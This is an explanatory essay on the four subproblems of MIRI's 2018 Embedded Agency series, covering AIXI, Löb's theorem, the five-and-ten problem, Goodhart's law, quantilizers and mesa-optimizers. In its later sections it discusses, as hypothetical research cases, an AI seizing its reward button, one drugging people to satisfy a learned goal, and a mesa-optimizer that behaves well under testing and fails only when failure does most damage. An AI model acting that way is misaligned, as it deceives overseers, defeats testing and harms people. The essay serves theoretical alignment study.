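# Embedded Agency's Four Subproblems: Distinct Problems or One Difficulty?

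## The 2018 division of embedded agency into four subproblems

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. Every person is an embedded agent, and so is any robot whose computer sits among the objects it moves. Most mathematical theories of rational choice instead describe a dualistic agent, which stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, published a series of posts on what goes wrong when theories of dualistic agents are applied to embedded ones. They sorted the open questions under four headings: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

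The four headings could mark separate problems that different people might solve independently. They could also be symptoms of one difficulty, in which case a real solution under any heading would also solve the other three problems. Demski and Garrabrant's own answer is less definite than either of these.

Demski and Garrabrant published the opening post on 29 October 2018 and the closing one on 8 November. The collected text, *Embedded Agency* (2018), appeared on the preprint server arXiv in early 2019, and they expanded every version of it in August 2020. MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists logical uncertainty and the prediction of rare catastrophes among the topics with new discussions.

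### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agents*, the opening post, Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He is clever enough to hold every game he might be playing entirely in his head. He is uncertain only about which game it is, and for any particular game he knows what any series of presses would produce. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is outside the game and nothing in the game can damage or rewire it.

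Emmy is playing real life. Her decision is an event in the world, and only one of the decisions open to her will happen, so it is unclear what picking the best one means. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it in her head. She can learn and rewrite herself, so she needs some assurance that her later self will still want what she wants now. And she is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so problems can start inside her as well as outside.

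Alexei's advantages all depend, at least partly, on his separation from the game. This is a first reason to suspect that the four subproblems are really one. It is a weak reason, though, because one cause can have several effects that need separate fixes, as when a storm damages both a roof and a telephone line.

### AIXI, the theory of Alexei

Alexei has a complete mathematical theory. It is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the definition into a single line, which is easier to follow in two steps:

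$$W(h)=\sum_{q\ \text{fits}\ h}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$\text{action on turn }t\;=\;\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_n}\sum_{e_n}\;(r_t+\cdots+r_n)\;W(h)$$

The agent and environment interact over *n* turns. On turn *t*, the agent sends an action $a_t$, and the environment replies with $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. A history $h$ is a full record of the actions and replies over all *n* turns. The part before turn *t* has already happened, and the rest is hypothetical.

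- Each $q$ is a program for a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, and stands for one way the environment might work. It fits a history if, given the agent's actions, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards in that history.
- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of a program, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more. $W(h)$ adds up the weights of all the programs that fit.
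- $r_t+\cdots+r_n$ is the total reward from the present turn to the last.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the agent's best reply to it. They alternate because the turns do.
- $\arg\max$ returns the action that begins the best plan.

The condition on $q$ already includes the observations from past turns, so it excludes any program that would have produced a different past. The formula therefore needs no separate term for learning.

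Suppose AIXI has one button press left and two programs fit the history so far, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Under the short program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. Under the long program, the left button gives 0 and the right gives 10. AIXI weights the programs 1/8 and 1/32, so pressing left scores 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 and pressing right scores 1/32 × 10 = 0.3125. AIXI presses right because the reward under the long program is ten times as large, while the short program has only four times the weight. If more presses remained, a reward of 0 after pressing right would rule out the long program, and AIXI would press left from then on.

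No computer can run the full version of AIXI, with all programs on its list. Hutter calls AIXI "only limit-computable", meaning that a machine could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but could never tell that it had settled. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an ideal can be instructive even if no computer can run it. They object that the environments on AIXI's list are computable and AIXI is not, so none of the worlds it considers could contain it. The theory defines good reasoning using an agent far bigger than its world, but Emmy has to reason about a world bigger than she is.

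One might try to repair AIXI by letting it predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined this version, which they call joint AIXI, in a very simple environment that returns each action as the reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably certain that the reward will copy the action. This is a worst-case result in which an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter also found that the predictor does learn every deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. It is therefore still unclear whether the repair works.

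### Realizability and logical uncertainty

Much of the argument about the four subproblems relies on two technical ideas. Realizability is the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Bayesian learning, in which an agent assigns each hypothesis a probability and updates it as evidence arrives, depends on this assumption more than its users tend to notice.

Suppose a learner believes that a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and gives each hypothesis an even chance, but the coin is fair. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of "70%" by 7/3, and every tail multiplies them by 3/7. A surplus of five heads therefore brings the odds to about 69 to 1 in favour of "70%", and a surplus of five tails reverses them. If the tossing continues, a fair coin produces both surpluses again and again, so the learner keeps switching forever between near certainty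 in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other. When predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability given to each outcome, the learner's total score never falls more than one bit behind that of the better hypothesis, but this guarantee is weak because both hypotheses are wrong.

Adding "50%" to the list of hypotheses fixes the coin problem. Emmy can't fix hers the same way, because her missing hypothesis is a full description of a world that includes her, and it does not fit in her head. AIXI's list contains every computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI agent is not on it. Game theorists use a corresponding assumption, called a grain of truth, that each player gives some probability to how the others really behave. MIRI's newsletter quotes Demski's more general point that,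 without a special prior, a Bayesian needs realizability to be sure of converging at all.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already believes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate it with a black box that has one input chute, two output chutes, and a Rube Goldberg machine inside, a complicated contraption that carries a ball from the top to one of the exits. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty about where the ball will come out, while someone who has the full blueprint but cannot work through it in time has logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory cannot represent the second kind, because it gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of what one knows, which implies that anyone with the blueprint already knows the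 exit.

The gap also disrupts ordinary learning. If the ball comes out on the left, that should count for or against the hypothesis that machine 12 is in the box, but a reasoner can't tell which without knowing where machine 12 would have sent the ball.

The blueprint example also shows that logical uncertainty differs from a failure of realizability. A reasoner with the right blueprint has the truth among its hypotheses, so realizability holds, but it is still logically uncertain. Similarly, an agent much smaller than the universe might know the exact laws of physics and the starting conditions but be able to derive almost nothing from them. The coin learner has the opposite problem, since it can do all the calculations and lacks only the true hypothesis.

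### Four complications and what each one inspired

Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which Emmy's situation differs from Alexei's, and they use each to introduce a subproblem:

- An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. This leads to **decision theory**.
- It is smaller than its environment. This leads to **embedded world-models**.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself. This leads to **robust delegation**.
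- It consists of parts similar to the rest of the environment. This leads to **subsystem alignment**.

Ordinary optimization starts from a function that maps actions to rewards and looks for the action with the highest value. Without clean channels there is no such function. The agent must instead use counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if it took some action, including actions it will not take. Soares and Fallenstein had already shown how hard these are to get right, using a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the program considers changing its own move while the copy's move stays fixed, defection looks best. But the copy runs the same code, so it cannot make a different move. A good counterfactual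 should change both moves together, but nobody had a general rule for what else in the world should change along with an agent's choice. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to handle an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that matches the agent's move only 98% of the time.

The embedded world-models subproblem concerns what a model should look like when it has to fit inside a small part of the thing it represents. It includes failed realizability and logical uncertainty. It also includes models at several levels of detail, since an agent that cannot track atoms must reason about tables and chairs and know when to switch between levels. Demski and Garrabrant add ontological crises, in which an agent discovers that its goal refers to things its best theory of the world no longer contains. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent whose goal is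 to produce as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent learns that physics is quantum mechanical, it has to work out what in the new theory corresponds to "atom".

Robust delegation concerns an agent that makes a more capable successor, or becomes one, and wants its goals to survive. The agent cannot inspect everything the successor would do because, as Soares and Fallenstein argue, a parent that could compute its successor's action in every situation would already be as clever as the successor. The parent therefore has to trust its successor on general grounds, a kind of reasoning that MIRI calls Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The natural argument for this trust, "my successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound", is unavailable to a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic,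 because such a system cannot prove its own soundness. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that for any statement P, if such a system proves that P is true if provable, then it proves P. Robust delegation also covers how the successor could learn the goals of a slower, more confused agent, and why it should let that agent correct it. Another part of the subproblem is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimizes the measure.

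In subsystem alignment, the danger comes from the agent's own parts. An agent that wants to save the world may decide that it needs money and start a subprocess that optimizes only for money. The subprocess may then propose plans that are profitable but disastrous. A designer can at least see a subprocess that somebody started on purpose. The problem is harder when a search covers a space of possible programs rich enough to include optimizers with objectives nobody chose. Demski and Garrabrant now call these mesa-optimizers.

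### What the authors claimed

The mapping is neat, but "Embedded Agency" says only that the complications "inspire a split" and warns against treating them as a partition, because they are "very entangled with each other". For example, an agent can improve itself because it consists of parts, so the third complication arises from the fourth. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of the agent, which removes the clean channels, so the second complication can cause the first.

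At the end of the post they say that the four are subproblems of one concept, embedded agency, and "are not four separate problems". This is a claim about where the problems come from and what they have in common. It leaves open whether solving one would solve another, and the longer text leans towards no. That text ends its survey with a list of things we do not know how to do, each of which would remain even if the earlier ones were solved. We do not know how to think about a world larger than ourselves. Where we can, we do not know how to think about the consequences of actions. Even then, we do not know how to think about what we want, and even with all of that, we do not know how to get a system to act on it reliably.

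The 2020 revision kept the four headings but drew more connections between them. For example, it linked one form of Goodhart's law to decision theory and another to subsystem alignment, and it brought realizability into the discussion of delegation.

Most of the problems in the 2018 series predate its four headings. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (December 2014) announced a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, along with six supporting papers. A July 2016 note gave the agenda the title "Agent Foundations". The agenda starts from three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, making it tolerate its designers' mistakes, and giving it good goals. Six research topics follow from these. The 2018 series covers nearly all of the same material but groups it differently.

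| Topic in the 2014 agenda | Challenge it served in 2014 | Main place in the 2018 series |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Reliable pursuit of goals | Embedded world-models |
| Decision theory | Reliable pursuit of goals | Decision theory |
| Logical uncertainty | Reliable pursuit of goals | Embedded world-models |
| Vingean reflection | Reliable pursuit of goals | Robust delegation |
| Error-tolerant design (corrigibility) | Tolerance of human mistakes | Robust delegation |
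| Value specification | Good goals | Robust delegation |
| No separate topic | None | Subsystem alignment |

Logical uncertainty was a separate topic in 2014 but one item among several in 2018. Three topics that had served different challenges were grouped under delegation. Subsystem alignment is the only new heading. The groupings changed this much in four years with a change of viewpoint, so they are partly a matter of presentation. This is not yet evidence about the problems themselves.

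Demski and Garrabrant themselves describe their research directions as largely a refactoring of the earlier agenda, a programmer's word for reorganizing code without changing what it does. Garrabrant repeated the description when a reader asked how much of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, embedded agency makes up. He answered that the agenda had looked like a pile of independent things that would be useful to understand, and that the new packaging presents mostly the same things as parts of one central mystery. He declined to give a percentage, and said he was trying to figure out what the other large pieces of the alignment problem are.

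The four subproblems divide up the concept of embedded agency, and nobody offered them as a division of alignment as a whole. The closing post, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, treats the research directions as an intellectual puzzle rather than an "instrumental strategy", and says that most of the research problems do not correspond directly to a particular way an AI system might fail. The four headings may omit some important part of AI safety, but that does not count against what was claimed for them.

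### How to tell one problem from four

The question of whether embedded agency is one problem or four is vague without a standard for what counts as one problem. The strictest standard is reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem yields a solution to another.

Finding the weight of each of two parcels and finding their total weight are different problems, although solving the first is enough to solve the second. If the parcels weigh 7 and 3 kilograms, adding those weights gives the total of 10. But the total alone doesn't determine the separate weights, because two 5-kilogram parcels would also weigh 10 kilograms together.

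Suppose somebody asks for the total weight of two parcels and how much heavier the first is than the second. If the total is 10 and the difference is 4, the first parcel weighs 7, which is half of 10 + 4, and the second weighs 3, which is half of 10 − 4. Asking for the total and difference is therefore in substance the same problem as asking for the two weights, because either answer can be worked out from the other, even though the wording and calculations differ.

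The literature on embedded agency contains many claims that one problem depends on another, and these are easy to mistake for claims that the two problems are the same. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, say that a theory of logical uncertainty seems necessary for a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals. If they are right, solving logical uncertainty would help with counterfactuals but still leave part of decision theory undone. To treat the two as one problem, one would have to show that a solution to logical uncertainty would also fully solve counterfactuals.

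Proper reductions need precise problems, and most of the problems here have not been stated precisely yet. Two rougher tests can be used instead. In the removal test, we remove one feature of the agent's situation and see which difficulties remain. For example, we could give Emmy unlimited memory and computing power, leave her inside her world, and ask whether she knows how to compare her actions. If a difficulty remains, the removed feature was not its only source. The entanglement that Demski and Garrabrant describe limits the test, because some features cannot be removed alone. An agent without parts, for instance, could not rewrite itself either. It is easier to remove self-modification and keep the parts, since an agent whose code nobody can alter may still have parts that work against each other.

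The transfer test takes a solution researchers have built for one subproblem and checks whether it also solves another. Successes are more informative than failures, because a failure may only reflect the method chosen. In the parcel example, a person who weighs both parcels together finds the total but learns nothing about the separate weights. Weighing them one at a time and adding also gives the total, and it solves the problem of the separate weights too. Several methods of different kinds should therefore fail to transfer before one suspects that the problems themselves are the cause.

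The four subproblems might also be partly separate. The economist Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), described nearly decomposable systems, whose parts affect one another, but only slightly compared with the workings of the whole, as *Complex systems* (2011) restates the idea. Simon's example, recounted in Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, is heat in an insulated building divided into rooms and cubicles. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so an engineer can study one room without tracing every draught in the building. If the four subproblems are related like this, someone working on delegation could make years of progress while assuming a rough account of counterfactuals, and would need the exact account only once the results had to hold for a whole agent.

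## The case that the four subproblems are distinct

Demski and Garrabrant's survey ends with a list of difficulties, each of which is meant to remain even for someone who has solved the earlier ones. If this holds for all of them, then solving embedded world-models does not solve decision theory, solving both does not solve robust delegation, and solving all three does not solve subsystem alignment. The four-line list contains no arguments, but the rest of the survey includes an example for each item.

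### A perfect model and the wrong banknote

An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, so it should obviously take the $10. Its world is tiny, and it has the complete source code of that world and of itself.

One standard way for a Bayesian agent to predict what would follow from an action is to calculate the probability of each result given that action, which is P(result and action) divided by P(action). This fails if the agent already knows that it will take the $10, because taking the $5 then has probability 0 and the calculation gives 0/0.

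An agent that reasons by proof never has to divide by zero, but it can do something worse. Demski and Garrabrant write the world and the agent as two short programs:

```
U (the universe):
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A (the agent):
    search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)",
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
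    if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

A() is the bill the agent takes, U() is the money it gets, and the arrow is the "if … then" of formal logic. Each program can use a trick called quining to refer to its own code and the other's.

The agent looks safe. It takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, and the $5 does not pay more. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. With □P standing for "P is provable", it reads:

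$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\;\to\;\Box P$$

In words, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose the system had a proof of S. It could check that proof to establish that S is provable, which together with S gives P. The system can therefore prove that if S is provable, so is P. By the theorem's assumption, it can also prove that if P is provable, P is true. Combining these, it can prove that if S is provable, P is true. This is equivalent to S, so the system can prove S and therefore P. An essay in Inference pairs the theorem with Curry's paradox, which uses the similar sentence "if this sentence is true, then P".

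To apply this to the agent, let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". Its second half looks plainly wrong.

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
4. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. The agent does not return 10. In formal logic, an "if … then" sentence whose "if" part is false counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
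6. So P is true.
7. Lines 1 to 6 establish that if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can go through the same lines, because it has the source code of both programs.
8. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
9. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but the agent stops searching at some point. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of the theorem that covers reasoners with limited memory and processing speed.

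The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense, but only because the agent does not take the $10. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved this statement, so the reasoning is circular. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), the post in the series that contains the example, readers asked why the same reasoning doesn't lead the agent to the $10. The agent's code treats the two actions differently: it takes the $5 if it finds one proof in favour of doing so, and takes the $10 only if it finds no such proof. Showing in advance that no such proof exists would require the system to prove its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do. An agent could instead look for any proof about what the actions pay and take the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it gets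 the $10 in this simple world, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly lengthen when the world gets harder to predict, so in a universe that does the same thing by more complicated means, the shortest proof is a spurious one.

Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, traces the trouble to comparison, because an agent that compares two actions has to reason about one it won't take. A satisficer instead acts as soon as it can prove that some action meets a fixed standard, such as getting at least $7. It takes the action its proof is about, so the "if" part is true and the proof can't be empty. With the $7 standard, it gets the $10. But someone has to choose the standard, and a satisficer with a standard of $4 would have no reason to prefer the $10. The problem returns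 for a "meliorizer", which keeps to a fallback option unless it can prove that something else is better. If the $10 is its fallback, it can prove that taking the $10 would pay $1, and so take the $5.

The satisficer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's work on whether agents can trust their successors, where Löb's theorem causes a different difficulty. An agent can therefore avoid the five-and-ten problem and still have trouble trusting its successors.

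The five-and-ten problem matters for the ladder mainly because more computing power does not help. The agent goes wrong only if it searches for long enough. It has complete models of both the world and itself.

### Doubt, exploration and the chicken rule

Demski and Garrabrant argue that adding uncertainty, many people's first suggestion, may not solve the five-and-ten problem. The suggestion is that no real agent can be sure its hardware works, so it need never give either action a probability of exactly zero. They reply that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the problem can have the whole problem inside that 95%. Uncertainty may also give the agent an expectation about the other action without making that expectation sensible. Suppose an agent is confident that it will go left, and thinks that only a cosmic ray hitting its circuits could send it right. It then expects going right to end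 badly, because by then it would be insane. If it goes left for this reason, its decision has nothing to do with what lies on either path.

In the comments, a reader called Gurkenglas defended a subtler version in which the agent always keeps an infinitely small chance of taking the other bill. Garrabrant replied with a case in which two agents with the same code each face the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Each agent now ignores proofs about its own choice, but it can still use Löb's theorem to prove that its twin takes the $5, in which case taking the $10 would earn nothing. Gurkenglas answered that the twin would also have a tiny chance of deviating, so the agent could not prove that their choices would match, and they left the matter unsettled. Garrabrant also objected more generally that the proposal tacitly assumes a separation between agent and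 environment.

The agent could also occasionally take each action at random, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. This gives it data about both bills, but only works if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. Even with unpredictable exploration, the agent can learn the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, interviewed by an excellent judge of character. Stealing once at random might benefit the applicant because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but a policy of stealing would be disastrous because the interviewer would foresee it and not hire them. Exploration measures the value of the random theft rather than the policy. Garrabrant also points out that the real world has no reset button, so an agent that keeps exploring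 will eventually try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

Agents that reason by proof have their own form of exploration, called the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it will take some action, it takes a different one. A consistent agent with this rule can't prove in advance what it will do, which blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. *Troll Bridge*, a write-up of results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a case in which the rule causes the trouble. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Getting across is worth 10, staying put 0, and an explosion −10. A troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, meaning that it had given crossing a probability of 0.

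Suppose the agent could prove that crossing is worth −10. It would then prefer to stay, so only the chicken rule could make it cross. If it did, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would be worth −10. Since a proof that crossing is worth −10 would make it so, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, and the agent stays put. It would stay even if the explosion were worth only −0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion. A version that learns from experience may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop.

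An agent without the chicken rule is vulnerable to spurious proofs, and adding the rule makes it vulnerable to the troll. Troll Bridge may be too hard to expect any reasonable agent to pass it. Another option is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from three common assumptions about knowledge and belief, and presents two logics that avoid the obstacle. Such a logic might block the spurious proof, but an agent using it would still need a way to work out what would happen if it took the other bill.

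The five-and-ten problem disappears when the agent has a boundary between itself and its environment. Demski notes in the comments that such an agent, if it ignored its own code and looked only at the universe program, would immediately see that the $10 pays more. By the removal test, then, the difficulty comes from the missing boundary and not from the size of the world, which is very small in this problem.

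Ian Televan, a reader, objected that the agent's code never tries to find the best action, so its failure to do so is unsurprising. Demski replied that somebody had once seriously proposed something like this code. A second example in "Embedded Agency" avoids the objection because it involves no badly written program. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then gives a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob's own payoff makes honesty his best policy, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. When Alice's card is low, showing it looks better, because she loses nothing, whereas if she hides it, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob knows that any card she hides is high, and she loses a dollar. This policy costs her an average of 50 cents a game, while always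 hiding the card costs 25.

Alice understands the game completely, but the natural way to choose still leads her to the worse policy. Updateless decision theory chooses the better one by following whatever policy the agent would have committed to beforehand, but it needs an agent that could have foreseen every situation it might end up in.

### A sound chooser with the wrong target

Even if somebody solved all this and the agent compared its actions perfectly, it would still need a standard to compare them by. Demski and Garrabrant imagine that AIXI's programmers hold a button and press it to reward AIXI whenever it does something they like. AIXI picks the plan with the most expected reward. Seizing the button brings more reward than working out what the programmers want, so AIXI becomes more likely to seize it as it gets better at choosing plans.

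Daniel Dewey proposed a different design, in which the agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores that outcome with its current utility function. A plan to tamper with that function gets a poor score, so the agent loses its motive to tamper. But somebody still has to supply the function. If the agent learns the function from people, it might give them a drug that makes them want nothing but the drug, since such people are easy to satisfy.

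Nobody can write down exactly what people want, so in practice an agent has to optimize a proxy, some measure that has gone along with the real goal so far. By Goodhart's law, the connection tends to break under this pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and MIRI's *New paper* (2018) illustrates all of them with height and skill at basketball:

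- *Regressional Goodhart.* The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects for a high score selects for noise too. If ability and noise vary equally, a player who scores 4 points above average is likely to be only about 2 points better. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably be worse than the best player, who is 6'3".
- *Extremal Goodhart.* Very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old connection no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
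- *Causal Goodhart.* Somebody changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but nobody gets taller by practising. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to someone who knows all the relationships. A company that builds many windmills in one area may change the wind speeds it based its plans on.
- *Adversarial Goodhart.* Somebody with other goals exploits the proxy. Aspiring players may lie about their height. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

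Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional kind "cannot be avoided", while MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, the post on this subproblem, calls it the easiest kind to beat, by Bayesian reasoning. The first claim is about the noise in the scores, and the second is about the disappointment it causes. A Bayesian who knows how noisy the scores are can mark them down and avoid being disappointed on average, but can't remove the noise. Sometimes the correction also improves the choice. Suppose true values are normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 1, and each score is the true value plus or minus 10, with even odds. One option scores 9 and another −9.5. The first must have a true value of −1 or 19, and 19 is 19 standard deviations from the mean, so the value is almost certainly −1. By the same reasoning, the second almost certainly has a true value of 0.5, so a Bayesian picks it despite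 its lower score. The correction depends on having the right prior, which is the realizability assumption again, and in many interesting cases nobody can compute it.

The extremal kind is more dangerous because it can set in suddenly. A proxy may look perfect under weak optimization and then fail completely once the agent optimizes well enough to reach unusual cases. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is meant to limit how hard an agent optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent that pursues its task of making money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

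A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution *P* over actions, for instance the things people ordinarily do in that situation. For actions drawn at random from *P*, the proxy's average error must be at most *c*. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *f*, and picks one of those at random according to *P*. Write *e(x)* for the size of the proxy's error on action *x*. Then:

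$$\text{expected overestimate}\;\le\;\frac{1}{f}\sum_{x\ \text{kept}}P(x)\,e(x)\;\le\;\frac{1}{f}\sum_{\text{all }x}P(x)\,e(x)\;\le\;\frac{c}{f}$$

The middle step allows for the worst case, in which every bit of the error falls on the actions that the quantilizer keeps.

If *c* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.1, the expected overestimate is at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. With 1,000 equally likely actions, for example, an average error of 0.01 means a total error of 10. The quantilizer keeps the best 100 actions, and if all the error falls on those, their average error is 10/100 = 0.1. If it kept only the best 10, their average error could be 1, and if it took only the top action, the error could be 10. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, a possible error of 0.1 is tolerable, but a possible error of 1 leaves no guarantee.

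The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions have the errors. But someone has to find a trustworthy distribution and know its average error. People will also be tempted to lower *f* a little, because results will seem to improve until they suddenly stop improving. And a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers. The derivation starts from a ranked list of actions, so it assumes that the problem of comparing actions is already solved. Deciding what to aim for is still hard under that assumption, which suggests that the two problems are distinct.

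### The right goal and a search nobody can check

Suppose now that the agent also has exactly the right goal. It has to break its task into parts, and it will not know how to do some of them, so it will have to search for something that works. Machine learning is this kind of search. For example, it is easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write the translation system directly.

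Demski and Garrabrant call a process an optimizer if it does a lot of computation to find something that scores highly on some objective. When an optimizer's search finds another optimizer, the first is the base optimizer and the second is a mesa-optimizer. Their objectives can differ because the search only requires the program it finds to do well on the cases it checks. For example, a base optimizer whose objective is to make pizza may find a program whose objective is to knead dough. The program also has to simplify the problem, since repeating the same search would be pointless, so it is likely to pursue a convenient proxy for the original objective.

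The stand-in may work well during the search but badly afterwards, when conditions change. In a worse case, the mesa-optimizer recognizes that it is in a search and behaves well to survive it. Researchers could try to catch this by repeatedly making it appear that the search has ended, but good average results would not be enough, because such a program can behave well every time except the one when failure does the most damage.

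To see whether enough testing could settle the matter, Demski and Garrabrant reduce the problem to its simplest form. We want a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 is a catastrophe. We can't understand the code, so we can only run the program and watch. Consider all the programs of length *L* that eventually print a 0, and let *BB(L)* be the longest time any of them takes to print its first 0. This is a form of the Busy Beaver function. To be completely sure that an arbitrary program of length *L* never prints a 0, we would have to watch it print *BB(L)* ones.

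This number grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. If a computable rule told us how long to test programs of each length, we could use it to find out whether a given program ever prints a 0, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. In the standard version, which uses simple machines with two symbols, the longest run that eventually stops is 6 steps with two internal states, 21 with three, 107 with four and 47,176,870 with five.

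Looking at the average program does not help either. Even if only one program of each length is this slow and all the others are easy to check, the average testing time over the roughly $2^L$ programs of length *L* is still at least $BB(L)/2^L$. Dividing $BB(L)$ by the computable number $2^L$ does not make the result computable. Preferring fast programs also does not help, because a slightly longer program can run far longer before it prints its 0.

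The goal in this example is correct and fits in one line, so a bad proxy cannot be the cause. The example also does not depend on the tester being part of the world. A dualistic agent searching through programs it could not read would face the same limit.

### Testing the ladder

The step from models to choices has the best support, since Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with a complete model and prove that it chooses badly. Their proof covers only agents of that kind. People easily take the $10, and so does the satisficer with the right standard. The example shows that a true model and ordinary logic are not enough for good choices, but it leaves open whether a better kind of model would be enough.

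A critic could object that if a good model of the world has to include what would happen under each possible action, then the agent's model was incomplete and the five-and-ten problem is a problem about world-models. The ladder depends on treating a model as a description of how things are. AIXI's hypotheses include more, since each is a program that returns an output for every possible action. AIXI can have such hypotheses because it is outside its world. For an embedded agent, working out what would happen under each action is the problem that Demski and Garrabrant assign to decision theory.

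Showing that a theory of choice can't supply the goal hardly requires a constructed example, because such a theory takes the goal as an input. AIXI's formula, likewise, contains rewards but no account of where they should come from. Of the four Goodhart mechanisms, the regressional one follows from simple statistics. Manheim and Garrabrant support the other three with small models and examples, which show that a proxy can fail in these ways but not how often it will.

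The last step, from goals to reliable action, mixes a proof with an assertion. The Busy Beaver argument proves that testing alone can't make us certain how an arbitrary program will behave. It does not establish that searches tend to return programs with bad objectives. Demski and Garrabrant support that claim mainly with one case, human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things.

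It also matters how much each step of the argument assumes. If a solved world-model meant that an agent knew every consequence of its beliefs, the agent would know what any program would do before running it, and the Busy Beaver argument in the last step would not apply. The first step should therefore assume only that the agent models the world about as well as a limited reasoner can. The five-and-ten problem remains under this weaker assumption. Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent without perfect logical knowledge may run into the same trouble, and Critch's version of Löb's theorem is about limited reasoners.

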